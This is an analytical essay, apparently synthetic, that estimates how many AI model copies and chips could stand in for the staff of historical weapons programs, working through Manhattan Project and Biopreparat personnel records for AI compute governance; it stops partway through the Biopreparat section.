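# Headcounts of Historical Weapons Programs as Benchmarks for AI Labor Needs

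## The argument from headcount to computing power

Staff records from weapons programs are among the few measures of how much work it takes to build weapons that can kill on a large scale, or to try and fail. Three programs had very different headcounts. The Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Biopreparat was the nominally civilian organisation through which the Soviet Union ran much of its secret biological weapons work. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made the nerve agent sarin with a far smaller team and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

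If a weapons program took N skilled people, how many running copies of an AI model, and how many computer chips, would do the same work? If it would take a very large number of chips, governments could prevent an AI-driven catastrophe of this kind by limiting who can use that much computing power, but such limits would do little to prevent one if a few dozen chips were enough. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question in which areas it is dangerous for a malicious actor to run AI models on a larger scale.

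The route from a headcount to a number of chips has four premises:

1. A program's staff shows how much labor the capability required.
2. The scarce part of that labor was cognitive: work that a person could in principle do through a computer, such as design, analysis, planning, supervision and writing.
3. AI can supply the cognitive part at a known number of tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) per worker per day.
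4. A developer can add copies of a model as a program adds staff.

The argument concludes with a number of chips. The sections on the three programs supply the staffing figures, and "Why a program's staff is not the minimum it needed" examines the inference from staff to required labor. "Work that needs hands, materials and practice" examines whether the scarce labor was cognitive, and the account of the Manhattan Project's workforce is also relevant to that question. "Converting workers into AI copies and chips" examines the token rate, and "Whether many copies work as well as many people" examines the comparison between copies and staff. "What the numbers imply for limits on computing power" discusses what the resulting chip count means for policy.

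### Copies, tokens and running a model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines *compute* as specialized chips together with the data centers and electricity that run them. A developer uses compute both to train a model and to run it. During training, the chips adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Each model is trained once, and a large training run can take three months or more. The finished numbers are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can load it onto chips and run the model, a process called *inference*.

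Each set of chips with the file loaded is one running copy. A second copy needs more chips but no second training run, whereas each human expert needs a separate education. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A group that has obtained a trained model therefore needs only enough chips to run it. The headcount argument concerns only this smaller requirement, which a limit on training compute would not affect once the model exists.

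A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. For a given model, each new token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, so tokens per day are a fair measure of how much work a set of chips can do. The count includes the long intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer, which is something like thinking.

The useful unit for comparing AI with human labor is the *AI worker-equivalent*, the amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work per day as one human worker. This can differ from one running copy of a model, because the same few dozen chips usually serve many requests at once, and a model may write faster than any person or need far more words to reach the same result. Chip counts are usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

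### Three ways to count a staff

The first premise is ambiguous, because "how many people worked on it" has at least three answers. Suppose a program employs 100 people for two years, and half of them leave at the end of the first year and are replaced by 50 newcomers. Its peak staff is 100. Its cumulative hires, meaning everyone who ever worked there, total 150. Its labor is 200 person-years, since a person-year is one person working for one year and the program had a staff of 100 for two years.

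| Measure | What it counts | Invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Peak staff | People at work at the busiest moment | 100 |
| Cumulative hires | Everyone who ever joined | 150 |
| Person-years | Staff multiplied by duration | 200 |

Turnover changes only the middle figure, the number of people hired. If people leave steadily through both years, at the same rate of half the staff a year, the program hires 200 people in all. This equals the number of person-years only by coincidence. If nobody leaves, the program hires 100. The work done is the same in every case, ignoring the time newcomers spend learning the job.

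Real turnover can be much higher. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports, from the project's own personnel records, that the construction force at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, turned over at an average of 20% a month. At that rate, keeping 100 people at work for two years would require hiring nearly 600. Operating staff at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, turned over at 6.6% a month. The project as a whole had a peak staff of about 125,000, used about 220,000 person-years of labor, and made roughly half a million hires.

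The last of these figures is the least certain. The hiring totals in the personnel report run past the war to the end of 1946, so Wellerstein estimated the wartime total by assuming a steady replacement rate of about 17% a month, which reproduced the known number of hires. He also notes that some people may have been hired, and so counted, twice.

Wellerstein argues that anyone who asks how many people it took to make the bomb wants the cumulative headcount. That seems right for questions about recruitment, secrecy or exposure to radiation. But a conversion into chips should use person-years, because the cumulative headcount includes both a carpenter who quit after a month and the person who replaced him, even though they filled one job between them. Peak staff still matters as a hint of how many people a program could usefully employ at once.

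Analysts must also choose whom to count. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the usual guide for research statistics, separates researchers, technicians, and support staff who contribute directly to the research. It also distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents, so two chemists who each give half their time to a project count as two people but one full-time equivalent. The European Commission, which follows the same manual, includes outside contributors who work as full members of the unit. Wartime record-keepers followed no such rules. The peak figure for the Manhattan Project includes contractors' employees but leaves out several thousand military personnel, and it combines physicists and concrete crews in one total.

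With person-years in hand, the four premises fit into one line of arithmetic. Let P be the program's person-years, s the share of that labor that AI could do, D the number of years allowed for the work, t the tokens that match one worker's day, and c the tokens one chip produces in a day. Then

chips = (P × s ÷ D) × t ÷ c

The part in brackets is the number of worker-equivalents that have to run at the same time. The invented program took 200 person-years, half of them cognitive labor. Assume for illustration that a worker's day takes a million tokens and that a chip produces ten million a day. Finishing the cognitive work in the original two years then takes 50 worker-equivalents running at once, on 5 chips. Finishing it in a month takes 1,200 worker-equivalents on 120 chips. The total chip time is the same in both cases. Converting a headcount into a number of chips therefore also requires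 a deadline, and the one-month deadline can be assumed only if the work can be split among 1,200 workers who start on the same day.

### Mass casualties without a number

The staffs of two weapons programs are comparable only if the programs sought comparable results, and there is no agreed number of deaths that makes a capability a mass-casualty one. Some of the most influential thresholds in AI policy don't specify a number. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has defined its danger levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by who would benefit, with no death count or staff size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definitions. CBRN-3 covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, given funding and up to a year. CBRN-4 covers a model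 that could substantially raise the capabilities of a moderately resourced state program with its own experts.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant informally used a threshold of 100 deaths when judging how far precautions could reduce the harm from dangerous AI capabilities. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks fall short of that threshold, but they easily exceed it if the injured count too. The atomic bombs far exceed it either way. Whether "a small team was enough" is true of a group can therefore depend on the threshold, and "mass-casualty capability" means little without a number. Even a number would not settle the question for Biopreparat, because the Soviet Union never used the capability it built in a war, so the program's potential has to be estimated.

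### Where the parts of the argument come from

No published work appears to make the whole argument for all three programs. Different writers have made parts of it, mostly while answering other questions.

The closest thing to a worked example covers only digital harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, broke each into tasks, and measured the compute that AI models would use to reproduce them. He used historical cases to set the scale because a researcher could otherwise model a campaign of a thousand posts as easily as one of a million. He varied the uncertain quantities in repeated simulations and concluded that ten V100s, a data-center chip several generations old, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. He concedes that nobody has fully shown that the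 small models he assumed, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, can do the tasks well enough.

This method can't be applied to weapons programs without changes. Puri counts what a campaign produced, so he doesn't have to infer the labor from the number of staff. That output is text, sound and images, all of which a computer can produce. A weapons program makes a physical product, and its surviving records are mostly payrolls.

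*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), most clearly states the step from payroll to required labor. It uses the Manhattan Project's costs and employment to show how much labor and money the bomb required. It also gives the best support for the idea that the scarce labor was cognitive. Ord divides the requirements into "insight", sudden progress by highly talented individuals, and "grind", steady progress that a government can buy with money and lower-skilled labor. All the scientific work made up only 8% of the project's cost, but Ord judges that no country could have gained many more elite scientists before the war ended. The budget therefore understates how much the project depended on those scientists.

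That evidence is weaker than it first looks. Scientists were scarce, but much of their work happens at a bench, and the argument requires labor that was both scarce and possible to do through a computer. It also requires the remaining labor to have been easy to get, and Ord's account does not suggest that it was. He describes the uranium route to the bomb as conceptually simple but larger than any earlier industrial project. A small group with unlimited scientific advice and no factories would still have had to do all of the industrial work.

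Advocates of the argument expect this objection to apply least to biological weapons. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman called the design of a pathogen "heavily cognitively weighted" compared with military hardware, and less dependent on large physical plant than nuclear weapons are. He also cited the Soviet program, at "something like 50,000 people", but drew almost the opposite lesson from its headcount. He said the program achieved little because the biotechnology of the day was inadequate. On that view, a large staff is evidence of poor tools, and a group with better tools might need far fewer workers, human or AI. He did not convert the headcount into a number of chips.

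The main source for the rate at which AI supplies labor is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which divides the tokens that OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the tokens that match one person's working day. The result is uncertain because estimates of a worker's day range from 240,000 to 8 million tokens, depending on the method. Epoch AI also limits the comparison to tasks that AI can already do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar order of magnitude from a different starting point. They estimate that a single leading developer's current compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once models reach expert level at running costs like today's.

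Both estimates describe an amount of labor that is changing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats growth in AI cognitive labor as roughly proportional to growth in compute, with effective training compute rising 10-fold a year and inference compute 2.5-fold, for a combined 25-fold. Part of that growth comes from better models that do more with each chip, so any estimate of the chips needed to match a given staff becomes too high over time.

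In its work on training and running models, Epoch AI explicitly assumes that copies add up like staff. Output equals the compute spent on running the model multiplied by a factor that depends on how much compute went into training it, so twice as many copies give exactly twice the output. Epoch AI lists this linear scaling among the unrealistic assumptions of its own simplified model of an AI economy. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it in AI research: extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and the most valuable work may be hard to divide. If the invented program's cognitive work cannot be split 1,200 ways, 120 chips will not finish it in a month, and whoever ran it would do better with fewer chips and more time.

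## The Manhattan Project: what its workers did

The United States took about six and a half years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission, in December 1938, to a working atomic bomb. Ord finds that serious work took up only the last three years. Before that, a badly run government committee led the effort with little money. In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge, and over the next three years the program spent more than 100 times as much as it had in the previous three. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons. The much larger sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford made the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

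Groves worked mostly through contractors. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, his command operated in many ways like any other large construction company. It bought and prepared sites, awarded contracts, hired people and put up housing. The chemical company du Pont built and ran Hanford, Tennessee Eastman ran one of the plants at Oak Ridge, and universities ran many of the laboratories.

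### From 125,000 jobs to 610,000 hires

The Manhattan District, the Army's name for Groves's command, kept a personnel history that includes the number of contractor staff for every month from April 1944 to the end of 1946. The headcount peaked in June 1944 at 125,310 people, of whom 84,547 worked in construction and 40,763 in plant operations and research. Wellerstein points out that the project had been little more than an idea on paper 22 months earlier.

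From a graph in the same history, he reads about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures up to December 1946. The difference, about 50,000, should equal the number of people still employed at the end. The payroll was 41,060, which is reasonable agreement for figures read off a graph. Dividing the project's 220,000 person-years by his estimate of about 485,000 wartime hires gives an average stay of less than six months.

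Most people who left did so by choice. Among construction workers at Hanford, three resigned for every one the contractor discharged. Of those who resigned, 26% gave their own illness as the reason, 19% were moving elsewhere and 14% had found another job, while only 2% complained about wages. Three quarters of the discharges were for absenteeism. The Manhattan District blamed turnover on the wartime economy, in which jobs outnumbered workers and people could move in search of better pay or conditions. Secrecy added to the turnover, because managers couldn't tell people why their work mattered.

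In August 1943 du Pont cut the construction week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among steamfitters, electricians and other trades that the site badly needed. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruitment improved, since longer hours meant more take-home pay. A 54-hour week is 35% longer than a 40-hour week, so a Hanford person-year was considerably more work than a person-year in most offices today.

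Keeping jobs filled took a lot of labor. Hanford hired more than 9,000 people in the month to 20 December 1943. The project employed traveling recruiters, used exit interviews to talk people out of leaving, and had its own staff to deal with draft boards. An organization that ran AI copies instead of employing people would not need most of this work, so the project's headcount overstates the labor that AI would have to replace.

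In other ways the official count is too small. It covers construction contractors and the supply, operating and research contractors that the Army paid for their costs plus a fixed fee. It leaves out soldiers and, apparently, ordinary suppliers who sold the project goods at a set price. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* suggests that more people were probably involved outside the direct staff than on it, but nobody has a good total for them. The figures in the rest of this section refer to contractors' staff unless otherwise noted.

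### Counting the person-years

Adding up the monthly payroll headcounts and dividing by twelve gives the total person-years. Some of the monthly headcounts follow.

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
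| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |

The 17 monthly totals from April 1944 to August 1945 add up to 1,871,814 person-months, or about 156,000 person-years.

Staffing before April 1944 has to be estimated. If the staff grew linearly from zero at the start of 1943 to the April 1944 figure, it averaged about 61,000 over those 15 months, which adds 76,000 person-years and brings the total to 232,000. Growth probably started more slowly. In monthly accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, only 11% of 1943 spending falls in the first five months. The total should therefore be somewhat lower than 232,000, which is consistent with the figure of about 220,000 that Ord calculated from a chart in the same personnel history. His figure implies about 64,000 person-years before April 1944.

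The split between construction and other work is less certain. Ord puts construction at about two thirds of the person-years, or 147,000, which looks too high. In the 17 months that the payroll covers, construction took about 75,000 person-years, and operation and research took 81,000. Even if all 64,000 of the earlier person-years had gone to construction, construction would total 139,000, or 63%. Some of them must have gone to operation and research, which already employed 34,000 people by April 1944. If that workforce had also grown in a straight line from the start of 1943, construction's share would be 54%.

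Strike records provide another check. The Manhattan District calculated that construction contractors lost 374,867 hours of work to labor disputes through the end of 1946, or 0.1% of potential working time, which implies about 375 million potential hours. At 54 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, that is 139,000 person-years. Subtracting the roughly 7,500 that came after August 1945 leaves about 131,000, or 60% of the total. Assuming a shorter working week would raise that figure.

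A reasonable division between these estimates is 125,000 person-years for construction and 95,000 for everything else. Whatever the exact split, more than half of the labor went into putting up buildings and installing equipment.

### Who worked where

Almost all of the construction workers were at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Oak Ridge peaked at 46,600 in April 1944, and Hanford at 43,800 in June. The camp for Hanford's construction workers housed 50,000 people at its height, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

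Oak Ridge and Hanford had similar peak workforces, but Oak Ridge took roughly 215 million hours of construction and Hanford roughly 125 million. The smaller sites account for about a tenth of the project's total. These figures are derived from strike records, which break down lost time by site.

Operation and research overtook construction on the payroll in November 1944 and peaked at 68,928 people in May 1945. Most of these people worked at Oak Ridge, where Tennessee Eastman alone had up to 22,500 employees. Wellerstein notes that Oak Ridge needed many more operators than Hanford. He puts Los Alamos, which the payroll lists as "Santa Fe Operations", at a couple of thousand people at most.

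If 2,000 contractor staff had worked at Los Alamos for two full years, they would have supplied 4,000 person-years, less than 2% of the project's total. The true figure for contractor staff is probably lower, because the laboratory had far fewer people when it opened in 1943. Many of the people at Los Alamos were soldiers, and the Manhattan District eventually allowed the Army detachment there 3,956 officers and enlisted men and women. Counting all of them as well for the same two years would raise the share to between 5% and 6%. This is an upper limit, because the detachment can't have been at full strength throughout and it did more than scientific work.

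### How many scientists

The project never took a careful census of its scientists, who worked at Los Alamos and other sites. The best available estimate is one that Ord obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a group that preserved the project's history. It puts the number at 6,000 to 10,000 nationwide, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. That implies 2,000 to 5,000 at the laboratory and perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 elsewhere, including Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley. The upper end for Los Alamos is hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's figure unless it includes soldiers, which is plausible because the Army had individually selected more than 3,600 men with scientific or technical skills for the project as a whole by the time of the Hiroshima bombing.

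The project had trouble finding enough of these people, and Los Alamos was especially short of physicists. According to Atomic Archive, Groves and James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the research, stepped in during fall 1944 to keep shortages from delaying the bomb, and Conant sent the laboratory more scientists. The Manhattan District thought that many scientists asked for more money than was justified, but paid it because the project could not succeed without them.

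The project also ran short of craftsmen. In June 1944 Oak Ridge and Hanford needed 2,500 more electricians to stay on schedule. Ordinary recruiting had failed, so Groves, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. Late that year the project needed another 190 machinists and toolmakers. The Army sent recruiting teams into six regions with authority to take men from other urgent war work over their employers' objections, and within a month it had the workers it needed. The project's scarce labor therefore included skilled manual work as well as cognitive work.

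The project also drew much of its expertise from existing companies. Du Pont filled many of its senior technical and supervisory posts at Hanford with people from other parts of the company, and Tennessee Eastman did the same at Oak Ridge with people from its own plant and from Kodak. The project's person-years include the time these people spent at the two sites, but not the years in which their companies had learned to design, build and run chemical plants.

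### Where the money went

Ord counts $1.83 billion of spending up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. The usual figure of $2.2 billion covers spending through the end of 1946. His breakdown by site and purpose follows.

| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 60% |
| Hanford | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
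| Aircraft and aircrew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Most of this list is fissile material production. Los Alamos and the other research make up the 8% that went to scientific work. About two thirds of the money went to building facilities and one third to running them.

Spending measures labor only indirectly. The project's cost averages about $8,300 per person-year. A common laborer at Hanford earned a little over a dollar an hour in 1945, or about $2,800 a year at 54 hours a week, before any overtime premium. Skilled workers earned up to twice as much. Even so, a large part of the money must have paid for equipment, materials and contractors' other costs, and no number of additional workers could have replaced that spending.

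Few people expected a project of this size at the start. The 1942 plan allotted $54 million, about 60% of the proposed 1943 budget, to the Army's share of the work, mainly engineering, procurement and construction. According to Atomic Archive, about $30 million was for university research and pilot plants, so research would have taken about a third of the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original estimate for the whole project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about 15 times that.

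The Congressional Research Service also compares the project with the Apollo program. Each cost about 0.4% of U.S. economic output in its peak year. In total, Apollo cost $98 billion over 14 fiscal years, and the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five, both in 2008 dollars.

### Why production took most of the labor

Ord's study includes a diagram of everything a country needed to build an atomic bomb. Boxes stacked vertically were all required, and boxes side by side were alternatives, so any unbroken path from top to bottom is a program that could have produced a bomb. At the top level, a country needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and the development of the bomb itself. It could use uranium or plutonium, but either way it had to obtain the material and design a weapon that used it.

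The diagram doesn't show the order of the steps, and Ord concedes that it misses some of the ways progress on one step helped with another. For each step he didn't divide further, he rated the difficulty based on how long the step took, how many of the rival programs failed at it, and the details of the case.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Easy | Almost every major power could do it in less than a year |
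| Medium | Some major powers failed or lost years |
| Hard | It took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort |
| Extreme | It took many years of science worldwide, or the largest industrial project ever |

The "extreme" rating covers two very different kinds of difficulty. One is scientific discovery. Physicists had been splitting uranium atoms for four years before anyone understood what they were doing. After the news broke, at least three of them independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. The Manhattan Project's headcount includes none of this work, because it was finished before the project began, and much of it took place in other countries.

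The other kind is quantity of work, and the clearest case is enriching uranium, to which Ord attributes about 60% of the budget. The job was so large that many scientists doubted early on whether the bomb was worth pursuing, and its size is why most of the labor went into production. One design can be used for every bomb, but each bomb needs its own fissile material, and the project had to build an industry before it could make enough for one.

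A headcount doesn't capture how difficult the design work was. Ord believes the plutonium bomb probably would not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Together they account for fewer than ten of the 220,000 person-years. A benchmark in person-years gives them the same weight as any three other employees, which is a serious weakness for estimating what AI would have to replace.

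The other countries that tried to build a bomb during the war had far smaller workforces. Japan's program quickly grew to about 100 researchers after it won moderate government support in 1941. The Soviet Union, which had set its program aside when Germany invaded, resumed it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. Neither had a bomb by the end of the war. This fits the view that building a bomb required industry as well as a laboratory, but doesn't prove it, because both countries were also short of uranium and neither government made a commitment on the American scale.

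A large workforce was useful in 1942 because planners could by then divide the job into tasks that different groups could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas (2020) call this property of a problem its "surface area". They argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that the United States could have devoted 40% of its economy to nuclear weapons research in 1932 and still probably not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was not ready, so nobody could have said what all those people should do. The 220,000 person-years are therefore the labor it took to finish a job that scientists had already broken into parts.

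### Several production routes at once

The project pursued several of the paths in Ord's diagram. The Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) has separate chapters on four production processes, three for uranium and one for plutonium. Two Oak Ridge plants, which enriched uranium by different methods, each accounted for about a quarter of the project's budget.

The Army paid for several processes at once because nobody knew in 1942 which would work on an industrial scale, and a bomb that arrived after the war would have missed its purpose. If the Army had tried one process at a time, it might have spent years on a failure before starting the next. Paying for several raised the chance that at least one would succeed in time.

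Both the uranium and the plutonium routes worked, and the project finished the first two bombs, one of each type, within three days of each other. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs. With hindsight, Groves could have saved more than half of the money by making only plutonium.

He could not have known this in advance. The plutonium bomb had such a serious design problem that Ord thinks the Americans might have abandoned the bomb if they had foreseen it. Some of the duplication also turned out to be useful, because the enrichment plants, which the Army had begun as alternatives, ended up working together.

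Pursuing parallel routes made the headcount larger than it would have been if the project had known from the start which route to take. But choosing plutonium alone would have reduced labor by less than it reduced spending. That cheaper route would still have needed tens of thousands of workers. Building Hanford took 125 million hours, or about 46,000 person-years at a 54-hour week, not counting anyone who ran the plant, designed the weapon or worked in a laboratory.

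### Two benchmarks

The benchmark for all workers is 220,000 person-years of contractors' staff, from late 1942 to August 1945.

A benchmark for cognitive labor has to start from the scientists, the only cognitive workers on the project with even a rough headcount. The project used 220,000 person-years of labor and had a peak staff of 125,000, or about 1.76 person-years for each job at the peak. At the same ratio, 6,000 to 10,000 scientists would have supplied 10,600 to 17,600 person-years. Applying the 8% share of spending that went to scientific work to the total person-years also gives 17,600, but this is a weak check because scientists earned more than laborers and the money also bought equipment. A figure of 15,000 person-years is reasonable, which makes total labor about 15 times scientific labor.

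Many scientists spent much of their time at the bench, so the cognitive part of their work was smaller than 15,000 person-years. But the count of scientists probably misses most of the engineers who designed the plants, as well as the managers, planners and clerks. There is no good figure for these people. If one in ten of the remaining 205,000 person-years was work of this kind, it would add about 20,000, bringing the total to about 35,000 and the ratio to about 6 to 1.

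The share of the Manhattan Project's labor that AI could do, *s* in the formula for converting a headcount into chips, is therefore about 7% if it covers only scientists, and about 16% with the allowance for engineers, managers and office staff. Over three years, these shares equal about 5,000 and 12,000 people working at the same time. The other 84% to 93% of the labor was mostly building and running plants.

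## Biopreparat: disputed totals and a large scientific staff

Nobody has published a staffing record for the Soviet biological weapons program comparable to the Manhattan District's monthly payroll, and the Russian government still keeps the program's files secret. The best-known headcounts for Biopreparat come from the memories of people who worked in the program. They are round numbers, and different writers apply them to different sets of institutions.

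The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in about 1928. By the late 1960s the effort was small compared with the nuclear, chemical and missile programs, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military command had considered ending it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits two men with reviving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering had military uses and that the Americans would probably exploit them. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the existing program since the 1950s, promoted the idea within the General Staff, which made most decisions about Soviet forces. In 1971 a secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat.

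The following April the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Once the treaty took force in 1975, the program violated international law. Its managers hid it from foreign governments and most Soviet officials.

### A civilian organization under military direction

Biopreparat presented itself as a pharmaceutical and vaccine company, and to some extent it was one. *Biopreparat*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the organization to 1973 and places it under the agency in charge of the microbiological industry. By the 1980s it was responsible for most of the Soviet Union's biotechnological production. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* describes a network of institutes built in parallel to the military laboratories. Civilian officials formally ran these institutes,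 and their civilian research provided cover for the weapons work.

The military directed the expanded program through the General Staff's new 15th Directorate, which Smirnov led until he retired in 1985. Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat scientists learned much of what they knew about the wider program from military colleagues, while working together or in relaxed moments. Even senior people at Biopreparat therefore had only a partial view of the program, though some of them later estimated its size.

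*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) divides the program into four main components: Biopreparat and the major facilities of the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large military testing ground. The Soviet Academy of Sciences also contributed, and the KGB had its own research program.

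### Where to draw the line

Most of the staffing figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years before he defected in 1992. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told members of the U.S. Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities. He said that Biopreparat had over half of the program's personnel, and that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons "to varying degrees" in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

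The same year, Jonathan Tucker's article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gave larger numbers, also credited to Alibek. It listed about 40,000 people at Biopreparat, roughly 15,000 at five Ministry of Defense institutes, and about 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture. Hundreds of scientists at the Academy of Sciences and an unstated number of people at the Ministry of Health and elsewhere brought the total to about 70,000.

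The two sets of numbers may not conflict, since Alibek may not have been responsible for everyone at Biopreparat, or the numbers may refer to different years. Still, the difference of 8,000 people is almost as large as Biopreparat's whole scientific staff.

The third source for the overall total is Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 book, the standard history of the program. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, they put the total at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff across many ministries and agencies.

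| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 32,000 | Military and civilian laboratories, with about 10,000 more in Defense Ministry laboratories | FAS, without naming a source |
| 32,000 | Biopreparat employees for whom Alibek was responsible | Alibek, from his time as first deputy director |
| 40,000 | All of Biopreparat | Alibek, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology |
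| Over 60,000 | Everyone who took part "to varying degrees" | Alibek |
| 65,000 | The whole program, including support staff | Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly |
| About 70,000 | Scientists and technicians in several state institutions | Alibek, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology |

Writers often put Biopreparat's headcount at 30,000 to 40,000, a range that includes both of Alibek's figures. Carl Shulman's "something like 50,000" for the Soviet program falls between the estimates for Biopreparat alone and those for the whole program.

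Which people to count depends on the question. The 10,000 people at the Ministry of Agriculture developed weapons against crops and livestock, so they belong in a history of the Soviet program but not in a benchmark for the ability to kill large numbers of people. The 10,000 to 15,000 people at the military institutes do belong in that benchmark because they worked directly on weapons. An analyst might leave them out because Biopreparat is better known.

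FAS reports that Biopreparat's staff was split more or less evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. If so, a total staff of 30,000 to 40,000 included only 15,000 to 20,000 people working on weapons. The split is hard to check, and some work, such as growing and studying dangerous microbes, could serve both purposes. Alibek's phrase "to varying degrees" raises a similar problem. A count in full-time equivalents would be lower than any of the totals in the table, but nobody appears to have made one.

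### How good the evidence is

Alibek had better access than any other public witness because he helped run Biopreparat until the year the government officially ended the program. But he was estimating from memory, and he had less direct knowledge of the military institutes than of his own organization. By 1999 he was chief scientist at an American company and was urging Congress to change its approach to biological defense. That gave him a reason to stress the size of the threat, although it doesn't show that he inflated it.

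According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people over about ten years. The official archives on the program were closed, and Russia had made it a crime to divulge information about it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas warn of "large gaps" in what is known about the program.

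Their total of 65,000 falls between Alibek's two totals, but this is reassuring only if the estimates are independent, which isn't clear. Alibek's figures for Biopreparat, the Ministry of Defense and the Ministry of Agriculture add up to exactly 65,000. This may be a coincidence, or the same few insiders may have supplied the numbers both times.

Western intelligence can't settle the disputed totals. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from Biopreparat, revealed in 1989 that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than the British or Americans had estimated. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that U.S. intelligence on the program was thin before 1972 and often of dubious value in the following decade.

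In *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the historian Anthony Rimmington draws on official documents about Biopreparat in Russian state archives and on interviews with British bioscience companies that dealt with it. The documents were probably available, despite the claim that the archives are closed, because Biopreparat's civilian side left records in the files of the ordinary economic administration, while the military files on weapons stayed secret. Such documents are better evidence than memory for what Biopreparat built and bought, but they are much weaker evidence for how many of its employees worked on weapons, because officials had every reason to leave that out.

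A headcount that starts in the 1970s leaves out the decades of earlier military work that Biopreparat could draw on, just as the Manhattan Project drew on the experience of du Pont and Kodak. Rimmington's earlier book, *Stalin's Secret Weapon*, uses declassified British intelligence reports to trace the program's origins, and argues that facilities created under Stalin still form the core of Russia's biological defense network.

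### Person-years and the scientific share

None of these estimates gives staffing year by year, so the total labor can only be estimated as a range. Biopreparat operated for about 18 years before President Boris Yeltsin banned the offensive program in 1992. If it had employed 30,000 to 40,000 people throughout, the total would be 540,000 to 720,000 person-years. If its staff had grown linearly from zero, the total would be half that, 270,000 to 360,000. The actual total is probably in between, because organizations like this tend to grow quickly and then level off. Even the lowest figure exceeds the Manhattan Project's 220,000 person-years, although much of Biopreparat's labor went to medicines, vaccines and other civilian work.

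Alibek's estimate for Biopreparat included about 9,000 scientists and engineers. FAS repeats the number but describes all 9,000 as scientists, out of more than 40,000 workers. It adds that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were experts on deadly pathogens. Tucker's article similarly describes all 10,000 people at the Ministry of Agriculture as scientists. That would give the ministry more scientists than Biopreparat, so the figure more likely covers its whole staff.

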